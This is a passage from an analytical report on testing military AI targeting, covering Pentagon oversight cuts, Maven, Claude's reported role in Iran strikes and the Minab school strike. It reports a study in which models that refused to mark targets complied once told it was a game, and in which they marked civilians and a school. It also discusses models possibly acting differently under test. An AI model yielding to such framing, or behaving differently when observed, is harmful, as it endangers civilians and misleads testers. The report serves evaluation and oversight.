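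The same guidebook, written mainly for independent government teams, recommends a longer list of methods for the earlier, developmental tests. The list includes assurance cases, attempts by testers to make the system fail, automated searches for the limits of good performance, and testing after the military has accepted the system. It also includes runtime assurance, in which a separate check monitors the system as it operates and can limit what it does. A program can skip these recommendations without breaking a rule.

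### Retesting and monitoring

A conventional missile may stay the same for years after its operational test. But Maven's developers sometimes retrained models overnight, and its Army users repeated their exercises with new software about every 90 days. The manual requires testing to keep pace with such changes. Test plans must state when and how often developers train each model, and record its version and changes in its performance. They must also provide for regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that worked before.

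A program must also decide in advance which changes will trigger another operational test. A new sensor is an obvious trigger, since accuracy fell after a sensor change in both Dougherty's study and the Air Force's experimental missile recognizer. A move from desert to jungle would be another. But a program under pressure could choose triggers so narrow that overnight retraining never requires a new test. The manual leaves the choice of triggers to the program, subject to DOT&E's review if the program is on DOT&E's list.

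Once a system is in use, test organizations must enable the "timely detection" of data drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model less accurate. They must also support monitoring, for example with automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The public accounts of Maven describe soldiers noticing such changes themselves, so these requirements would be a clear improvement. But the manual does not specifically require people to review a random sample of the images in which a detector found nothing.

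### Fewer people to check the tests

Because the rules leave so much to judgment, experienced people need to review the test plans. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E approves test plans and any exceptions to the manual. On May 27, 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. The order reduced its civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

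The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian positions in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
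| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total shown | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column falls 37 short of 126, probably because it leaves out two directorates that the reorganization abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of them handled policy and emerging technologies. Cyber assessment has regained most of its positions, while land warfare has about a quarter of the positions it had.

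The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts explain at most part of that drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to almost six, then fell to just under four when the office regained 15 positions. This is a rough measure of workload, since some positions are administrative and the office also has military staff.

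Frequent software updates would add to that workload. An officer who oversees four AI programs, each releasing a new model every 90 days, would at least have to decide whether to retest about 16 versions a year. That may be manageable if automated tests flag the important changes, but the officer has to know enough about the technology to judge the results. DOT&E staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, including some in areas where they lacked expertise.

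Hegseth's order also ended contractor support. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which had scored the unexploded-shell demonstrations, managed DOT&E's central store of test data. After its work stopped, the staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

The cuts have been only partly reversed. Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The next request nevertheless cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees urged Hegseth to restore DOT&E. They complained that the Pentagon had still not given Congress an analysis of the cuts' effects.

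The public has also lost access to test results. According to the same letter, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026. Terrill (2026) reported the removal a month later in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Much of the public evidence about Patriot's operational test before the Iraq war comes from such reports.

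### The case for moving faster

Hegseth argues mainly that slow fielding also puts soldiers at risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Maven's experience in Ukraine partly supports him, since holding back the retrained models for a full test would have left users with models known to work badly.

He also argued that DOT&E duplicated other offices' work. His order cited an internal review that had found "redundant" functions not required by law, and it predicted savings of $300 million a year. The military services do have their own test organizations, and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth said the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. Without such an analysis, outsiders can't tell how much of the work was duplicated or how long DOT&E's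 reviews had delayed any program.

Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported a different motive. According to unnamed sources, the office was cut at least partly because it planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defense program. Their claim, even if true, does not show whether the office was efficient.

A third argument is that developers learn more from real use than from long tests beforehand. Maven's early software, for example, improved once someone worked on it beside the analysts. The Pentagon's test rules already extend testing into operations, which is consistent with part of this argument. In December 2025, GAO criticized the department's test policies for not consistently including practices that can make testing faster, such as bringing in testers early. That is a reason to change how testers work, but little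 reason to have fewer of them.

Learning through use is also much better at revealing false alarms than misses. People can easily spot a cloud labeled as a school bus, but they may never notice that the system missed a missile launcher.

Measuring misses need not cause much delay. A permanent test team can collect withheld images for likely theaters before a war starts, then run each new model on them quickly. Tests with soldiers take longer, so officials and testers face a harder choice there between speed and evidence.

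### The case for independent testers

Critics argue that the people responsible for delivering a weapon shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* warned that the cuts could remove an independent check on weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after problems with weapons including the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save.

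GAO's audit is the best recent evidence for the critics. The loss of staff and the interruption in data access are well documented. The warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls comes largely from DOT&E's staff, who know the work but have an interest in the office's size. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but reported no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Fewer testers and no public reports would make such a case harder to discover.

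Patriot's history supports the critics only in part. An independent office can make a problem harder to ignore, but it can't make anyone repair it. The weakness of Patriot's IFF equipment went unrepaired long after it was known, but engineers did correct the firing fault that testing had found.

Critics also worry about staff using less demanding routes to buy weapons. One such route, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to develop and field prototypes quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of the about 110 efforts on this route. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some testing that the law requires on other routes. The manual's rules apply to AI systems on every route, but if a program is not on the oversight list, DOT&E does not review whether its plans are good enough.

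### Pressure on the rules in 2026

The June presidential memorandum extended the push for speed from the test office to the rules. According to Senator Gallego's office, the memorandum's aim for the directive is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revised directive compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. An update could also improve the rules, for example by clarifying whether they cover software that selects targets but doesn't fire. The update's effect on testing will depend on which requirements the Pentagon treats as unnecessary.

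The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The milestones she lists, none of which concerns testing, include nominating a commander, creating career fields for robotics and asking Congress for new authority to buy equipment.

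In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have ways for a person to supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. Such a collection could have helped Patriot units in 2003, when batteries in different countries saw false tracks but didn't tell one another.

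The bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The House passed its own version of the defense bill in July. The full Senate had not passed the committee's bill by September 18, when POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, reported that the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text.

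## Whether the lessons hold for language models used in targeting

Patriot and the image recognizers sort what a sensor picks up into classes that people chose in advance. A language model instead learns from very large amounts of text, and often images, and can respond in writing to almost any request. In 2026, the US military used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to help select targets in Iran.

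### Claude in the Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign that began on February 28, 2026. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both descriptions may refer to the same work, but the roles they describe need different tests. A ranked list of targets needs to be much more accurate than a list of points of interest, which can contain many wrong entries as long as officers investigate each one.

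Senior officials said the Pentagon also relied on Maven to help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). They were describing the whole platform, of which Claude was only one part. In a statement quoted by EurAsian Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's defense uses. He also said that no current model was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

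Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what intelligence agencies send them. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and NGA, the imagery agency, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands to help develop targets. The public accounts don't say how many of these people reviewed Claude's output, how long they spent on each target, or how many targets they rejected.

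The pace alone does not show whether the review was adequate. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel. A hundred analysts working ten hours each could spend an hour on every target if they did nothing else, while ten would have six minutes per target. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day over its first 38 days.

Supporters of AI targeting say it protects civilians by making strikes more precise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, consider the public evidence for this poor. They cite the monitoring group Airwars, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the campaign. That total does not show whether AI raised or lowered the number of deaths, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without it.

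### The school at Minab

On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including more than 120 children, while Iranian officials said at least 175 people died. A preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible. UN-backed experts later cited the strike as a possible war crime, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

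The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016, a wall went up between the two. Satellite images examined by The New York Times showed that the watchtowers had also been removed, three public entrances opened and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Air Force Times noted that the school had its own website.

Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using outdated DIA data that still labeled the building as a military target. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably a human error and unlikely to have come from new technology.

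Later accounts described a larger role for software. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not exchange information. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes that report and lists outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

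None of this establishes what Claude did. Maven combines databases, image detectors and a language model, so it could have recommended the school simply by passing on DIA's label. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan (2026), *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). In July, members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by late October the Pentagon had not published them. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, what information that person had and how much time there was to check it still matter.

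### What the Vals AI study measured

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI tested commercial models on images of the Minab site, among others. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers three tasks. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the company tested 14 models from eight developers.

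For the first task, the researchers built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armored vehicles, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They asked models to mark targets in drone images generated from almost 200 camera views of the scene. In the second task, models reported whether they could see people in pictures from an observation drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the aftermath. In the third, models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of the area around the school.

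The models complied with most requests to identify targets. Terrill (2026) reported in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models did so immediately, and almost all did when told it was for a game. No separate safety filter blocked a request. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Many models marked the school in Minab as a target. In one run of the second task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, although it received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

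The study mainly measured willingness. Vals AI states that it did not set out to test how accurate the models were, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how well they would work within the US military's procedures. The marks on civilians and on the school are evidence of serious errors, but they don't give an error rate that would apply in the field. To estimate that rate, testers would need a realistic mix of military and civilian objects and clear instructions about what counts as a target.

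A model's willingness to identify targets matters most for misuse by people outside the armed forces, which was one of the study's main concerns. For an armed force, a model that refuses to identify a real missile launcher has missed a target. The study also tested models without the classified records, imagery and human reviewers of a system like Maven, so it cannot show how often a fielded system would propose a school as a target. Its results are still a good reason not to assume that a general-purpose model will notice a school in a satellite image.

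### Where the experience carries over

A language model's operating conditions include the age, language and completeness of the documents it receives. At Minab, the building's use had changed, but the record did not reflect this. Analysts had an equivalent problem at San Luis Obispo, where they rejected a 37-mm shell because their information about the site did not include shells that small.

Software that language models write also fails when conditions change. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote code to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle that was already marked in the first camera frame. The table shows the results for Opus 5, the version of Claude that did best.

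| Simulated vehicle | Launches that hit it |
|---|---|
| Parked, brightly colored | 80% |
| Moving at road speed | 47% |
| Moving, with roadside clutter and changes of speed | 30% |
| Low contrast with the background | 8% |
| Camouflaged, evading or among decoys | Almost none |

This test measured the model's code, not its own ability to recognize vehicles, but contrast, clutter and decoys also caused trouble for the Army's infrared recognizers. The 60 launches in each setting came from only five programming sessions. Launches from the same session shared much of their code, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 60 independent trials.

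When a model looks for something rare, false alarms can still outnumber correct detections, but the rare thing is sometimes a mistake rather than a target. Targets are rare when a model searches a mass of intelligence for new ones. When it checks a list that officers have already drawn up, most entries are real targets and mistakes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed sites are no longer military, and that a model catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It raises about 58 warnings, of which 14% are correct, and officers in a hurry may start to ignore the warnings.

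The mix of cases can also inflate a language model's score. Anthropic asked models to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. So many of the users lived around New York that a program naming New York every time had a median error of only 727 km. Mythos Preview, another version of Claude, had a median error of 20 km. Anthropic published both figures, which let readers see how much of the score could come from the mix of users.

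Leakage is harder to rule out than it was for radar images, because a model's training data may include much of the public web. The Twitter posts had been public since 2010, so Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. No model did better than it would have by always answering New York. This makes memorization less likely, but a model could remember a post without remembering the pseudonym attached to it. Anthropic ran a stronger check in a separate test on photographs, using pictures from after the models' training data ended, and got similar results.

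The Minab images could have the same problem. News reports after February described the school and its position beside the base. A model might leave the school unmarked because those reports were in its training data, and that result would be poor evidence of how it would treat other schools.

People may also accept a language model's mistakes. Khlaaf, a safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, argues that there is little practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision aid whose user defers to it. Hawley had reached a similar conclusion about Patriot crews. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

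These accounts make over-reliance plausible, but none measures how often officers accept a wrong answer from a language model. Kane and Chaudhry expect officers to defer more readily to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. But written answers could also make checking easier, since a model can cite a document for each statement, while a box drawn around a vehicle by a target recognizer comes with no explanation. A trial with deliberate errors in the model's summaries would help show which effect is larger.

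### Where it carries over only in part

The standard scoring methods for recognizers need a fixed list of answers. A confusion matrix has one column for "tank" and another for "truck", but a language model may describe a building as a barracks, a former barracks or a school with a military neighbor. Its answer may also run to a page. If the page contains 20 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. Some errors also matter much more than others. A wrong construction date may do no harm, but leaving out a playground could lead to a strike on a school.

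A model can also describe things that do not exist. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that didn't exist, models invented an answer up to 94% of the time. Newer models may do better, and a model in Maven can draw on documents. Still, as with recognizers, a test should allow "unknown" as an answer and include cases where that is the right answer.

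Some tasks have no single right answer. Two competent officers may rank the same targets differently or choose different weapons. Anthropic faced a simpler version of this problem when it tested whether models could tell which simulated social media accounts belonged to the same person. The evidence was often too thin for a perfect score, so Anthropic compared each model with the best score the evidence allowed, an idea close to the Bayes error. This method worked because Anthropic had generated the data. For a real list of targets, testers could ask several officers to rank it separately, then check whether the model differed from them more than they differed from one another. This would measure only agreement, since the officers could all be wrong.

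Suppliers can also change the model. Kane and Chaudhry contrast generative models, which change constantly, with older military AI that stayed fixed after testing. Maven was a partial exception, because its developers sometimes retrained detectors overnight. But they were changing a detector for a known military task, whereas a supplier may update a language model to write better code and unintentionally change how it summarizes intelligence.

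The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. On May 1, the department raised the number of suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every 90 days, testers would have about 32 models a year to examine and a month for each. They could keep up only if they had a withheld set of test files ready before each release.

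Broad training is the best reason to expect language models to cope with some changes that defeat more narrowly trained recognizers. Shaya's radar network was trained on only two kinds of scene and lost most of its accuracy in new ones. Anthropic tested how well models could locate 6,000 photographs from around the world without search tools. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km. Top players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from street images, had a median error of 151 km on a similar task with different pictures.

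Those photographs were mostly ordinary scenes from the ground, so they provide little evidence about radar or overhead images. Mythos Preview placed only 24% of them within 1 km, while a strike requires coordinates accurate to within meters. Broad knowledge can also mislead a model. When shown a photograph of a Cape Town pub called the Stags Head, two other versions of Claude became stuck on a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand.

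Khlaaf argues that generative AI cannot handle the new situations that arise in war. The results on photographs taken after training suggest that this is too broad if it means all new material, but no enemy had altered those photographs to deceive the models. In the drone simulations, which are a closer comparison to war, camouflage and decoys defeated nearly every attempt.

Finally, a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use. An infrared recognizer with fixed software gives the same output for the same image, whether the image comes from a test range or a battle. A language model's output also depends on how its instructions describe the situation. In the Vals AI study, models that had refused usually complied when the researchers told them they were playing a game or altered the images to look like a game. This is not evidence that models recognize a test without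 being told, but if they did, their behavior could change in the same way. Testers can reduce the risk by mixing test files with real ones, in the same format and with the same instructions.

### A test statement for a summary of a proposed target

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the model together with its data, its users, the command structure and the pace of work. The Pentagon's claims about its own tools can cover much less. It says that software for checking information about civilians, including an assistant called AskSage, cut the time needed by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't show how many schools or clinics the software missed.

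Suppose a model reads the file on a building proposed as a target and summarizes it for the officer who must decide on the proposal. A test statement for the model might read as follows, with all numbers illustrative.

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | One version of the model, with fixed instructions, summarizes the building's present use in a page and gives a date and source for each claim. The officer approves the building, rejects it or asks for more information. |
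| Operating conditions | Buildings on or near military bases in one country. Files contain 5 to 50 documents in English or Persian, some of which conflict. The newest is between a week and ten years old. The officer has ten minutes per building. |
| Ground truth | Two analysts who have not seen the summary establish the building's use on a set date, from evidence that includes sources outside the file. A third settles disagreements. Testers report any building whose use remains uncertain. |
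| Costliest error | The officer approves a building that civilians are using. |
| Test cases | 300 buildings in civilian use and 700 in military use, all at different sites and withheld from the developers. |
| Required result | No approvals among the 300, and no more than 35 of the 700 rejected or delayed. |
| Outside the test | Moving targets, choice of weapon, estimates of civilian harm, forged documents, later versions of the model and a faster pace. |

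By the 3/n rule, a perfect result on the 300 civilian buildings would put the rate of wrong approvals below about 1%, which may not be low enough for a large campaign. If officers considered 13,000 buildings and civilians were using 130 of them, a 1% rate would still mean one or two wrong approvals.

The statement counts the officer's decision as well as the text because the officer can miss a playground mentioned on the last line of a summary. Testers should also score the summaries separately. If the officer approves a school as a target, the testers can then tell whether the model left out the evidence or the officer overlooked it.

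Ground truth would be the hardest part to get right, because analysts cannot visit buildings in enemy territory. The testers could add former bases in allied countries, some of which are now schools or offices, and send someone to check them. The ground truth for these sites would be more certain, but the documents about them would differ from those in the expected theater, so the testers should report results for the two groups separately.

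Testers would also have to decide how the file reaches the model. At Minab, information that the site had changed apparently existed but never reached the main targeting database. If testers always gave the model a complete file, they would not test the step that failed there. For 100 of the civilian buildings, they could leave the decisive note in a separate system, where an analyst would normally have stored it. An approval would then count as an error even if the summary accurately reflected every document the model received. Finding no errors in those 100 cases would put the rate of this kind of failure below about 3%.

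A second group of officers should decide on the same buildings in the same amount of time, but without the summaries. The military could then see whether the model reduced wrong approvals or only made the work faster.
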